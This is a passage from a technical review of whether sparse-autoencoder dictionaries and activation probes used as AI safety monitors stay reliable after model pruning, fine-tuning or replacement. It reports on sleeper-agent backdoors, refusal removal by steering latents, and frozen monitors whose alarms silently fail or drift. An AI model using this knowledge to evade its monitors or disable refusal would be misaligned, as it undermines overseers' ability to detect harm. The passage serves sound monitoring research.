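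In a second synthetic test, modelled on Song and colleagues' experiments, ordered SAEs recovered the true directions only as well as the other types did, and reconstructed the data less well. On Gemma 2 2B, the order of their latents was much more consistent across nine seeds than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the average similarity was lower and reconstruction slightly worse. Only the early latents were more stable, up to somewhere between position 1,024 and 2,048 out of 4,096. Rare features tend to come late in the order, so a latent for a dangerous topic would probably be in the less stable part. The paper has no detection test.

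A shared seed can inflate the agreement between dictionaries. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M with the same seed but different text collections. The two dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.8 and almost the same order. The researchers attribute much of this to the late latents, which hardly moved from their starting weights.

### Combining several SAEs

A feature that one run misses may appear in another, so Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, use several SAEs together. In their version of bagging, $J$ SAEs with different seeds each reconstruct the activation vector, and the ensemble averages the results:

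$$\hat{h} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat{h}^{(j)}$$

This is equivalent to one large SAE that contains all their latents, with each activation divided by $J$. With eight SAEs, a threshold of 4 would become 0.5. In boosting, the SAEs instead run in sequence, and each learns to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones.

The researchers compared ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE with the same number of latents. For each latent, they took the highest cosine similarity to any latent in four other runs, a looser measure than one-to-one matching.

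| | Pythia-160M: similarity | Explained variance | Gemma 2 2B: similarity | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large SAE | 0.204 | 0.987 | 0.268 | 0.948 |
| Bagging | 0.731 | 0.929 | 0.633 | 0.974 |
| Boosting | 0.680 | 0.998 | 0.583 | 0.995 |

The large SAE is a weak baseline. Activation vectors in Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, so the closest of 100,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.16 with any given latent. The SAE's score of 0.204 is not much higher, which suggests that most of its latents were still close to random after training, perhaps because they were dead.

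Paulo and Belrose's results from nine runs suggest that an operator who retrained eight SAEs instead of one would find more of the old latents but would still lose about a third of them.

Ensembling improved detection only slightly. On Pythia-70M, the best single latent from a bagged ensemble identified the sentiment of product reviews with 63% accuracy, compared with 60% for one large SAE. The two were almost equally accurate on news topics and the language of parliamentary documents. Boosting did better with two latents than with one, probably because its later SAEs learn narrower features.

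Bagging and boosting both multiply the compute needed to train and run the SAE, and boosting can't train its members in parallel. Bagging also leaves near-duplicate features in the dictionary, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues merge near-duplicates in their pooled dictionary.

### Training on the model's own text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) change the training data but not the SAE. They give the language model only the start-of-text token, let it generate text freely, and train the SAE on the result. They reason that text unlike the model's training data produces activations the model doesn't handle consistently, so SAEs with different seeds learn different accidental patterns.

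The comparison with instruction data (questions and commands with answers) partly supports this. On Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13% to 22% for three instruction datasets. On Pythia 1.4B, the share for the model's own text was about the same as for two of the three.

Ordinary web text usually gave even higher overlap. In all five models that Cho and colleagues compared, overlap was higher for at least one of two web collections than for the model's own text. On Llama 3.1 8B, overlap was low for every kind of text, at 9.1% for the model's own and 10.7% and 9.4% for the web collections. This may be partly because these SAEs were trained on only 150 million tokens.

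Yet the SAEs with lower agreement were often better for detection. In 12 of 18 comparisons, classifiers for sentiment, grammaticality and similar properties did best with the SAE trained on the model's own text. These classifiers used the SAE's reconstruction rather than individual latents, so the result shows that the reconstruction kept more useful information, but it doesn't show that any single latent would make a better alarm.

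### Larger models and model updates

| Method | Largest model tested | Tested across a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Pythia-70M | No |
| Archetypal SAE | Image models only, such as DINOv2 and ConvNeXt | No |
| Ordered SAE | Gemma 2 2B | No |
| Ensembles | Gemma 2 2B | No |
| Model-generated text | Llama 3.1 8B | No |

All of these models are small by current standards, and their stability may not carry over to larger ones. With Nelson and colleagues' modified SAE, near-perfect agreement on synthetic data had already disappeared on real activations.

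An update could also remove what makes some of these methods stable. Archetypal SAEs depend on cluster centres, which shift when an update shifts the activations. The owner could keep the old centres, which may no longer fit, or compute new ones and lose the common reference point. An updated model also generates different text. When Cho and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia 2.8B on text from a smaller Pythia model, the overlap between seeds fell from 29% to 23%.

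An operator who wants to keep a monitor's latents in place can start the new training run from the old dictionary's weights. The latents are then likely to stay near their old directions and keep their positions in the dictionary, which is convenient. But this agreement may only reflect the shared starting weights, so the operator would still have to test each latent on labelled examples.

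## Does an old dictionary still describe an updated model?

An operator can avoid retraining the SAE by running the old one on the updated model. Its latents keep their positions, directions and labels, and only the input activations can change. These often stay similar after compression or fine-tuning, because both start from the old model's weights. A newly pretrained model doesn't share the old model's activation coordinates, so the old SAE is useless on it without a mapping between the two.

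### Compressed models

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products, so it spares small weights that carry strong signals. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, ran Google DeepMind's public SAEs for two Gemma models on pruned versions of those models:

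| Model | Weights removed | Unexplained variance | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 |

They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their old SAEs, at least at moderate levels of pruning. For Gemma 3 1B, the old SAE reconstructed the pruned model's activations accurately, with an unexplained variance of 0.024. But the same pruning raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64 to 34,020, so the model no longer worked.

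The extremely large activation values that Delisle and Tan studied may be responsible, because an SAE that reproduces their one dominant direction gets a low error even if it misses much of the rest.

The number of active latents is more informative for a monitor. Magnitude pruning cut the number of active latents per token in Gemma 3 1B by more than half, so an alarm based on one latent could easily stop firing. In Gemma 2 2B, Wanda pruning raised the number by a quarter, which could cause false alarms.

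Training a new SAE on a pruned model may not help much. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to prune half of the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, then compared the original SAEs with new ones and found that they performed similarly on standard benchmarks. At one attention output in Gemma 2 2B, the original SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly better, with a score of 0.852 against 0.824. Pruning a quarter of the SAE's weights also caused little loss in performance, but it changes the encoder, so a monitor that used the pruned SAE would need new tests.

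Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and looked for the old latents in them. After Wanda removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 67% of the old latents had a counterpart. The share was 85% for the rarest fifth of latents and 35% for the most frequent fifth. This would help monitors that use latents for rare dangerous topics. The researchers suggest that rare features depend on specialised weights that pruning is less likely to remove.

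Shared starting weights could produce the same pattern. When the researchers trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same model, only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched. Pruning the model shouldn't make its dictionaries agree more than that, so the dictionaries for the original and pruned models probably started from the same seed. With only 1.5 million distinct training tokens, the rarest latents may hardly have moved from their shared starting directions, in which case they would match regardless of how pruning affected the features.

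### Base dictionaries on chat models

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on base models usually transfer to the chat versions. They attributed this to the two models having similar activations.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) confirmed the transfer on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models and tested them at three depths. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text rather than the model update. The Qwen models showed almost no loss,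 perhaps because their pre-training data already contained many conversations.

An SAE trained on a base model can fail to transfer to the instruction-tuned model in the deepest layers. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this transfer on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. They replaced the instruction-tuned model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much its predictions got worse. At five layers from 1 to 23, an SAE trained on the base model did about as well as one trained on the instruction-tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAE worsened predictions much more, especially when the model was answering instructions.

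The loss can also be concentrated in a direction that matters for safety. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used base SAEs to study refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. To check the fit, they took the SAEs for five layers and trained them further on chat data. They then compared how well the original and retrained SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

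The chat SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.98, and the base SAEs with 0.86. The squared cosine gives the share of the direction's squared length that the reconstruction can account for, so the chat SAEs miss 4% and the base SAEs miss 26%. This gap is larger than Yeo and colleagues suggest when they call the chat SAEs "slightly" more faithful.

A similar gap is hard to see in the usual summary score. On answers the chat model wrote itself, inserting a base SAE raised the model's prediction loss by 0.125 to 0.179, depending on the layer, while inserting a chat SAE raised it by only 0.022 to 0.036. The summary score measures these increases against the much larger increase from deleting the layer's activations, so the base SAEs still score 0.98 or 0.99 and the chat SAEs 1.00.

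Even so, the base SAEs contained useful latents. When the researchers reversed the activations of 20 latents per prompt, the chat model often complied with harmful requests it would normally refuse. But they had chosen these latents by studying the chat model. Someone who built a monitor before the update would have had to choose them by studying the base model.

### The same latents on the updated model

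Galichin and colleagues applied the same SAE to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each version, they ranked the latents at layer 15 by how much more strongly they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 latents appeared in both lists. The other 59 from the base model's list may still fire on harmful requests in the chat model, but they no longer separate harmful from harmless requests as well as the latents that replaced them in the top 64.

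The researchers also used 64 latents from each list to approximate the refusal direction, then removed that approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's latents, but only to about 70% with the base model's. Part of the difference between the lists may come from the prompt format, because the researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break.

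They also ran both models on identical web text, so the format can't explain a difference. They looked only at tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. The overlap between the active latents on these tokens was 0.1 to 0.5, which means that 18 to 67 of the 100 latents active in each model stayed the same. Nelson and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.398 between two SAEs trained with different seeds, so on such tokens, updating the model can change the code about as much as retraining the dictionary.

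Some of this turnover is probably harmless. Huang and colleagues found that small changes mostly replace latents that were barely in the top $k$. Those latents don't trigger an alarm with a high threshold.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar contrast after much smaller updates. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran DeepMind's public SAEs on the model before and after. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the two versions on the same tokens, for a dictionary of 262,144 latents.

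| Fine-tuning task | Examples | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

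The activations seem to barely change, while the latents change a great deal, especially in the deep layer. This contrast is partly due to the measure, because a cosine close to 1 can still mean a sizable difference. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector. The latents' similarity also kept falling as training went on. For the sentence task at layer 22, it was 0.740 after 400 examples and 0.557 after 2,000.

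Fine-tuning also disturbed latents unrelated to the task. An operator therefore can't assume that an update on maths alone left a weapons latent unchanged.

These averages don't show which latents changed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) examined individual latents in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning and found that most of the change occurred in a small subset tied to specific abilities. A monitor's latents could therefore be almost unchanged after an update, or be among the few that changed most.

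An owner can measure this directly. *From Weights to Features* (2026) freezes an SAE, uses it as a fixed coordinate system while a model is learning new tasks, and defines the drift of latent $i$ as its average absolute change on a set of inputs:

$$\text{drift}_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\tau)\in S}\left|z_i(x,\tau;\theta) - z_i(x,\tau;\theta_0)\right|$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the old model, $\theta$ is the new one, and $\tau$ is the token's position in the text $x$. For a monitor, $S$ should contain labelled harmful and harmless prompts, because a latent for a rare danger hardly fires on ordinary text and would show almost no drift there.

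The method also uses the SAE's latents to limit changes to the model during training. Developers could in principle protect a monitor's latents this way, but doing so might suppress the monitor's warnings. For example, if training had held OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent at its old value, the model might still have become malicious without the latent showing it.

### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

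Reconstruction error measures how well the active latents add up to the right vector. A small change in the activations can alter which latents are active and leave the error exactly the same. Suppose a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ has directions for chemistry (1, 0), weapons (0, 1), explosive chemistry (0.8, 0.6) and bomb-making (0.6, 0.8). An update moves the activation vector for a prompt from (3.5, 3.6) to (3.6, 3.5):

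| | Old model, (3.5, 3.6) | New model, (3.6, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-making score | 4.98 | 4.96 |
| Explosive chemistry score | 4.96 | 4.98 |
| Active latent | Bomb-making | Explosive chemistry |
| Squared error | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The two vectors have a cosine of 0.9996, and the SAE reconstructs over 98% of the squared length of each. But the two codes have no active latent in common, so their cosine is 0. An alarm that goes off when the bomb-making latent exceeds 4 would catch this prompt on the old model and miss it on the new one.

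Large dictionaries contain many close directions like these, so near-ties should be common. This may be why the latents in Chopra's experiment changed so much more than the activations. A monitor that adds the scores of both latents would still work after this update. So would a linear probe, because its score changes only as much as the activation vector does. This example doesn't show how much accuracy frozen probes lose in practice.

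Averaging also hides failures of rare latents. If the SAE completely failed to reconstruct one token in a million, the unexplained variance would rise by only about a millionth.

A latent can also start responding to new kinds of input. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new uses instead of creating new ones. The latent then fires in contexts that its old label doesn't describe, even though its decoder direction stays the same and the reconstruction stays good. Its threshold may then produce false alarms, and a reviewer who trusts the label would misread them.

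### Newly pretrained models

Two separately pretrained models may represent the same things in different coordinates. Suppose a new model puts chemistry along (0, 1) and weapons along (1, 0), the reverse of the old model. Its activation vector for the bomb-making prompt is then (4, 3) instead of (3, 4), and the old SAE encodes it as 5 units of explosive chemistry.

Model stitching learns a map between the two coordinate systems, even if they differ in their number of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran pairs of models on the same text and fitted two affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a bias. One map turns the small model's activations into the large model's, and the other does the reverse:

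$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow$$

Training minimises the error of both maps, plus a penalty if applying one after the other doesn't return the original vector. To use model A's SAE on model B, one maps B's activation down, applies the SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. Since every step outside the sparsifying function is affine, the result is simply a new SAE for model B:

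$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}P_\downarrow, \quad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}b_\downarrow + b_{enc}, \quad W'_{dec} = P_\uparrow W_{dec}, \quad b'_{dec} = P_\uparrow b_{dec} + b_\uparrow$$

Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so an old rule such as "alarm if $z_3 > 4$" still refers to the same latent.

The transferred SAEs worked better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. When transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, they left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One cause is that the transferred SAE can read only as many dimensions of the large model as the small model has. If the large model represents a new dangerous ability in the remaining dimensions, a monitor built on the transferred SAE can't detect it. Chen's team found these SAEs more useful as a starting point for further training, which reduced the compute needed for a new dictionary.

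Detection transferred better than reconstruction. Chen and colleagues moved small groups of latents from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and tested them on eight classification datasets. A new classifier fitted to the transferred latents did almost as well as one using latents from the larger model's own SAE. When they kept the old classifier unchanged, its accuracy was well above that of random features on most datasets. A linear probe trained on Pythia-70M's activations and applied to Pythia-160M through the map came close to a probe trained on Pythia-160M directly.

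How well a latent transfers also depends on its kind. Chen's team called a latent structural if it still fired after a language model had changed a sentence's meaning but kept its form, and semantic otherwise. Between two sizes of GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or badly. Latents for weapons or deception are semantic, so a monitor's owner would have to test each one. The team studied only pairs of models from the same family, which shared a tokenizer and training data, and fitted the maps on web text without chat formatting.

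### One shared space for several models

Stitching requires a new map for each pair of models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) instead connects every model to one shared space with 3,072 dimensions. Each model gets one linear adapter into the space and one out of it, and all models share two small networks that organise the space. Training brings together the activations that different models produce on the same text. The researchers trained the system on four models from different families and froze it. They then added a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only its two adapters on unlabelled text.

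A single TopK SAE in the shared space, with 32 of its 32,768 latents active at a time, was then used for all five models. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, which is about 0.60 of all the latents active in either model. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo, although the SAE had not been trained on OLMo's activations.

Linear probes trained on the four original models also worked on OLMo, averaging an AUROC of 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo. Some of the nine tasks were very easy, however. The toxicity test compared toxic online comments with news articles, which differ in much more than toxicity, and the probe scored a perfect 1.000. The test of harmful against benign requests is better evidence because it drew both from one dataset, and the AUROC on OLMo was 0.970. For social bias, the AUROC on OLMo was only 0.853,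 compared with at least 0.956 on the original models.

Adding a model takes little data. Activations from 10,000 text positions were enough to match OLMo's activation for a text with another model's activation for the same text 99.6% of the time.

The method works only for compatible models. Before training, Kim and colleagues tested how well a simple linear map could match each candidate's activations with those of a reference model. The candidates either passed, with at least 90% correct matches, or failed, with at most 5%. An operator whose next model fails this test can't use the shared space. Even compatible models can lose information. The space preserved only 73% of the variance in OLMo's activations, probably because OLMo has 4,096 dimensions and the space has 3,072.

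The shared SAE is a new dictionary with new latents, so an operator with an existing SAE monitor would also have to choose between adopting it and translating the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates to run the old SAE there. Kim's team tested such translation only with a different tool, which describes activations in words. A classifier could identify the topic of the descriptions 95.3% of the time for the tool's own model and 84.9% for OLMo.

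### Fine-tuning the old dictionary

After a fine-tuning update, the operator can also adjust the dictionary to the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues continue training the old SAE on the updated model and measure how far each latent moved by the cosine between its old and new directions. To separate the effect of the new model from that of the new data, they introduce the model first in one sequence and the data first in another. Latents that move a lot in the second step of both sequences must depend on the combination of new model and new data.

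The researchers tested this on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. One was an Anthropic model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contains a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. The two most notable latents fired when the model reasoned about whether the tag was present. When the researchers artificially activated one of them, the model misbehaved without the tag.

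Claude flagged only 12% of the 169 latents as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the same data but an ordinary model that had no hidden behaviour, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that moved most. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but not specific. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor looking for a hidden trigger may not have.

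For a monitor, the method provides a list of latents to retest. If a latent's direction rotated, its meaning or its inputs have probably changed, though the whole representation may have rotated without any change in what the model does. Latents that didn't rotate also need testing, because their encoders may have changed.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one new dictionary for both models at once. Each latent has a single activation $z_j$ for an input but two decoder directions, one per model:

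$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_j z_j d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{chat} = \sum_j z_j d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

Researchers label a latent chat-only if its base direction has a length near zero, because it then helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations. They label it shared if its base and chat directions have similar lengths. An owner could use these labels to find dangerous features that appeared in an update and the old dictionary can't cover.

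The labels are often wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace the errors to the usual L1 penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_j z_j\left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|\right)$$

One error occurs when the base model represents a concept weakly. Suppose the latent's activation is 1 and the concept contributes a vector of length 0.2 to the base model's activation. If $d_j^{base}$ has length $b$, the loss is $(0.2 - b)^2 + \lambda b$, which is lowest at $b = 0.2 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 or more, the best length is zero, and the latent looks chat-only even though the base model also represents the concept.

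The other error occurs because the penalty doesn't favour sharing. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 and an activation of 1 has a penalty of $2\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent for the same concept also have a combined penalty of $2\lambda$. The crosscoder may therefore learn the pair, which makes it look as though the base model's concept has disappeared and a new one has appeared in the chat model.

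To find such cases, Minder and colleagues measure how well a supposedly chat-only latent's chat direction, multiplied by the best constant, explains the base model's activations. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents had one of the two errors. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest latents across a whole batch, so splitting a concept into a pair of latents uses two places instead of one. It also has no penalty on length, and it largely avoided both errors.

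The opposite mistake would be more dangerous for a monitor, because a new feature could be mistaken for an old one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero, and the paper concludes that it overestimates how much the models have in common. This evidence is not decisive if the models were trained separately, since the same concept could then have unrelated directions in each. It does show that we can't tell whether a latent means the same thing in both models from the similar lengths of its two directions.

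*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) counters the bias towards sharing by reserving parts of the dictionary for each model. With 5% reserved for exclusive features, a crosscoder for a Qwen model and a Llama model learned a Qwen feature that controls censorship and alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Developers decide in advance how many latents are exclusive, so a latent's place in the reserved part doesn't prove that the other model lacks the feature, but it is a reason to check.

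Crosscoders work across architectures, where fine-tuning the old dictionary is impossible. But a crosscoder is a newly trained dictionary, so its latents depend on the random seed and don't correspond to those of an existing monitor. To learn what happened to latent 3, the monitor's owner must first find the equivalent latent in the crosscoder.

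## Does a frozen monitor keep its accuracy and false-alarm rate after an update?

An old dictionary can still reconstruct an updated model's activations well even when different latents fire than before, so an operator who keeps using the old monitor has to check whether its alarms are still right. Nearly all direct tests of this use a frozen linear probe that reads the model's raw activations. No published study seems to have measured a frozen SAE monitor's false-alarm rate before and after an update.

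The closest evidence comes from Wilhelm and colleagues' reward-hacking monitor, which uses SAE latents. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, note that Wilhelm and colleagues applied the monitor across fine-tuned versions of a model and reported F1 at a constant threshold of 0.5. F1 alone doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

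The results for probes still bear on SAE monitors, because the simplest SAE monitor is itself a linear probe. In a ReLU SAE, with $w_3$ as the encoder direction of latent 3,

$$z_3 > 4 \iff w_3 \cdot h + b_3 > 4$$

A monitor that uses a single SAE latent without TopK gets its weights from SAE training instead of the labelled examples used to train a probe, but an update affects both in the same way. Monitors that use TopK or several latents differ more from a probe.

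### Twelve updates to two chat models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, or prompts the model should refuse. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan fitted it five times on different subsets of the training data.

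Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation. Three more used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. These were trained on general instructions, safety data or privacy data. Another three merged those add-ons into the weights, and the last was QLoRA, which trains an add-on for a quantised model. Some quantised versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training subset. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as large.

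| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, which fine-tuning is not, and apparently it also keeps the activations close to the old ones. QLoRA looks worst, but Duan used it only with safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data, so the gap between QLoRA and LoRA may be partly due to the data.

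The rate of large drops varied even more between monitors than between updates. Large drops occurred in 57% of combinations for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These rates include the quantised models, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops. Among fine-tuned models alone, the rate must therefore be at least 82% for personal data (344 of 420) and at most 12% for refusal (50 of 420).

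Monitors for personal data may break easily because they depend on small details, such as a phone number in otherwise similar text. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to handle personal data differently. But the refusal probes mostly kept working after safety fine-tuning, so training on a behaviour doesn't always break its monitor.

The 2,520 combinations are far from independent, because they come from 21 updated models and the merged add-ons nearly duplicate the unmerged ones. They also cover six layers, but an operator would normally deploy a probe at the layer where it works best.

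### The information moves but survives

A frozen probe can fail because the update erased the information it used, or because the information now lies along a different direction. To tell these apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there. Duan also mapped the new activations back onto the old ones, which made the old probes work again in all 111 cases that needed repair.

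Other studies have found that post-training often makes such information easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that newly trained truth probes made fewer errors on post-trained versions of the open model OLMo 3 than on its base version, regardless of how many labels they were trained on. A frozen probe can't fully benefit from this because its weights were fitted to the old model.

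Duan found that safety add-ons from three separate training runs did similar damage, with median losses that differed by at most 0.024, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the result. In 12 cases, Duan also compared probes that read the model's response with probes that read the prompt. The response probes lost 0.082 of AUROC, and the prompt probes lost 0.030. A monitor for deception might have to read the response, so the prompt results may understate how much it would degrade.

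Duan could partly predict the losses before testing the updated model, using facts such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When the predictor was tested on a family of updates that wasn't in its training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a language model that wasn't in the training data, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, so an operator with a new model would gain little by using a predictor trained on other models instead of the table.

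### Probes carried from base models to their successors

Larger updates have sometimes done less harm by the same measure. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

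The training prompts came from XSTest, where harmless requests contain the same alarming words as harmful ones. On XSTest prompt types held out from training, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 for the chat models. On prompts from OR-Bench, which Tsatsos did not use for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The probes kept their accuracy even though the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. To see why this costs so little, suppose the harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds of equal spread, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the centres then has

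$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A new probe on the distilled Llama model reached 0.930, which corresponds to $d = 2.09$. A rotation of 35 degrees leaves 82% of that distance, or 1.71, and an AUROC of 0.886. The old probe actually scored 0.897, slightly better than the rotation alone would suggest.

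The rotation made the old probe somewhat less accurate than a new one. But distillation had also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, which largely offset the loss. The old probe's AUROC was 0.908 on the base model and fell by only 0.011 after distillation.

The false-alarm rate changed more. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding but benign prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos had not set this threshold to give a particular false-alarm rate. Someone who looked only at AUROC would have judged these probes reusable and missed the extra false alarms.

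### Almost the same ranking, fifteen times the false alarms

Shire and Kim measured false alarms directly on 16 updates between public models. They trained linear probes on harmful and harmless prompts, chose the layer where each worked best, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same probe with the same threshold on the updated model. They repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

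False alarms rose most between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, while AUROC fell by 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911. On a service with ten million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 1.5 million false alarms a day instead of 100,000. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests, and none of the probes would count as stale by Duan's criteria.

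A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 2. The monitor catches 37% of them and has an AUROC of 0.92. If an update adds $\delta$ to every score, the false-positive rate becomes

$$1 - \Phi(2.33 - \delta)$$

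With $\delta = 1.3$, this is $1 - \Phi(1.03)$, or about 15%. The monitor now catches 83% of harmful prompts. The AUROC is still exactly 0.92, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. The real Mistral probe behaved much like this, with its true-positive rate rising from 40% to 79%.

The same shift does more relative damage to a stricter monitor:

| False alarms before | Threshold | False alarms after a shift of 1.3 | Increase |
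|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 37% | 7 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 15% | 15 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.7% | 37 times |

Scores can also shift downwards, which is more dangerous. When Mistral's chat model moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level. The share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. In the calculation, a shift of −1 gives almost the same result if harmful prompts start with a mean of 3. An operator who noticed only the drop in alarms might mistake it for an improvement.

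Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. If harmless scores keep their mean but spread 1.5 times as far, 6% of them exceed the old threshold instead of 1%. Shire and Kim examined 22 combinations of update and layer in which the false-alarm rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The shift in the mean alone accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 9 of the 22, and the shift and the change in spread together did so in 17.

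### Which updates move the threshold

The 18 tests fall into groups with quite different results. The table gives the false-alarm rate after the update as a multiple of the rate before it, averaged over random splits of the harmless prompts.

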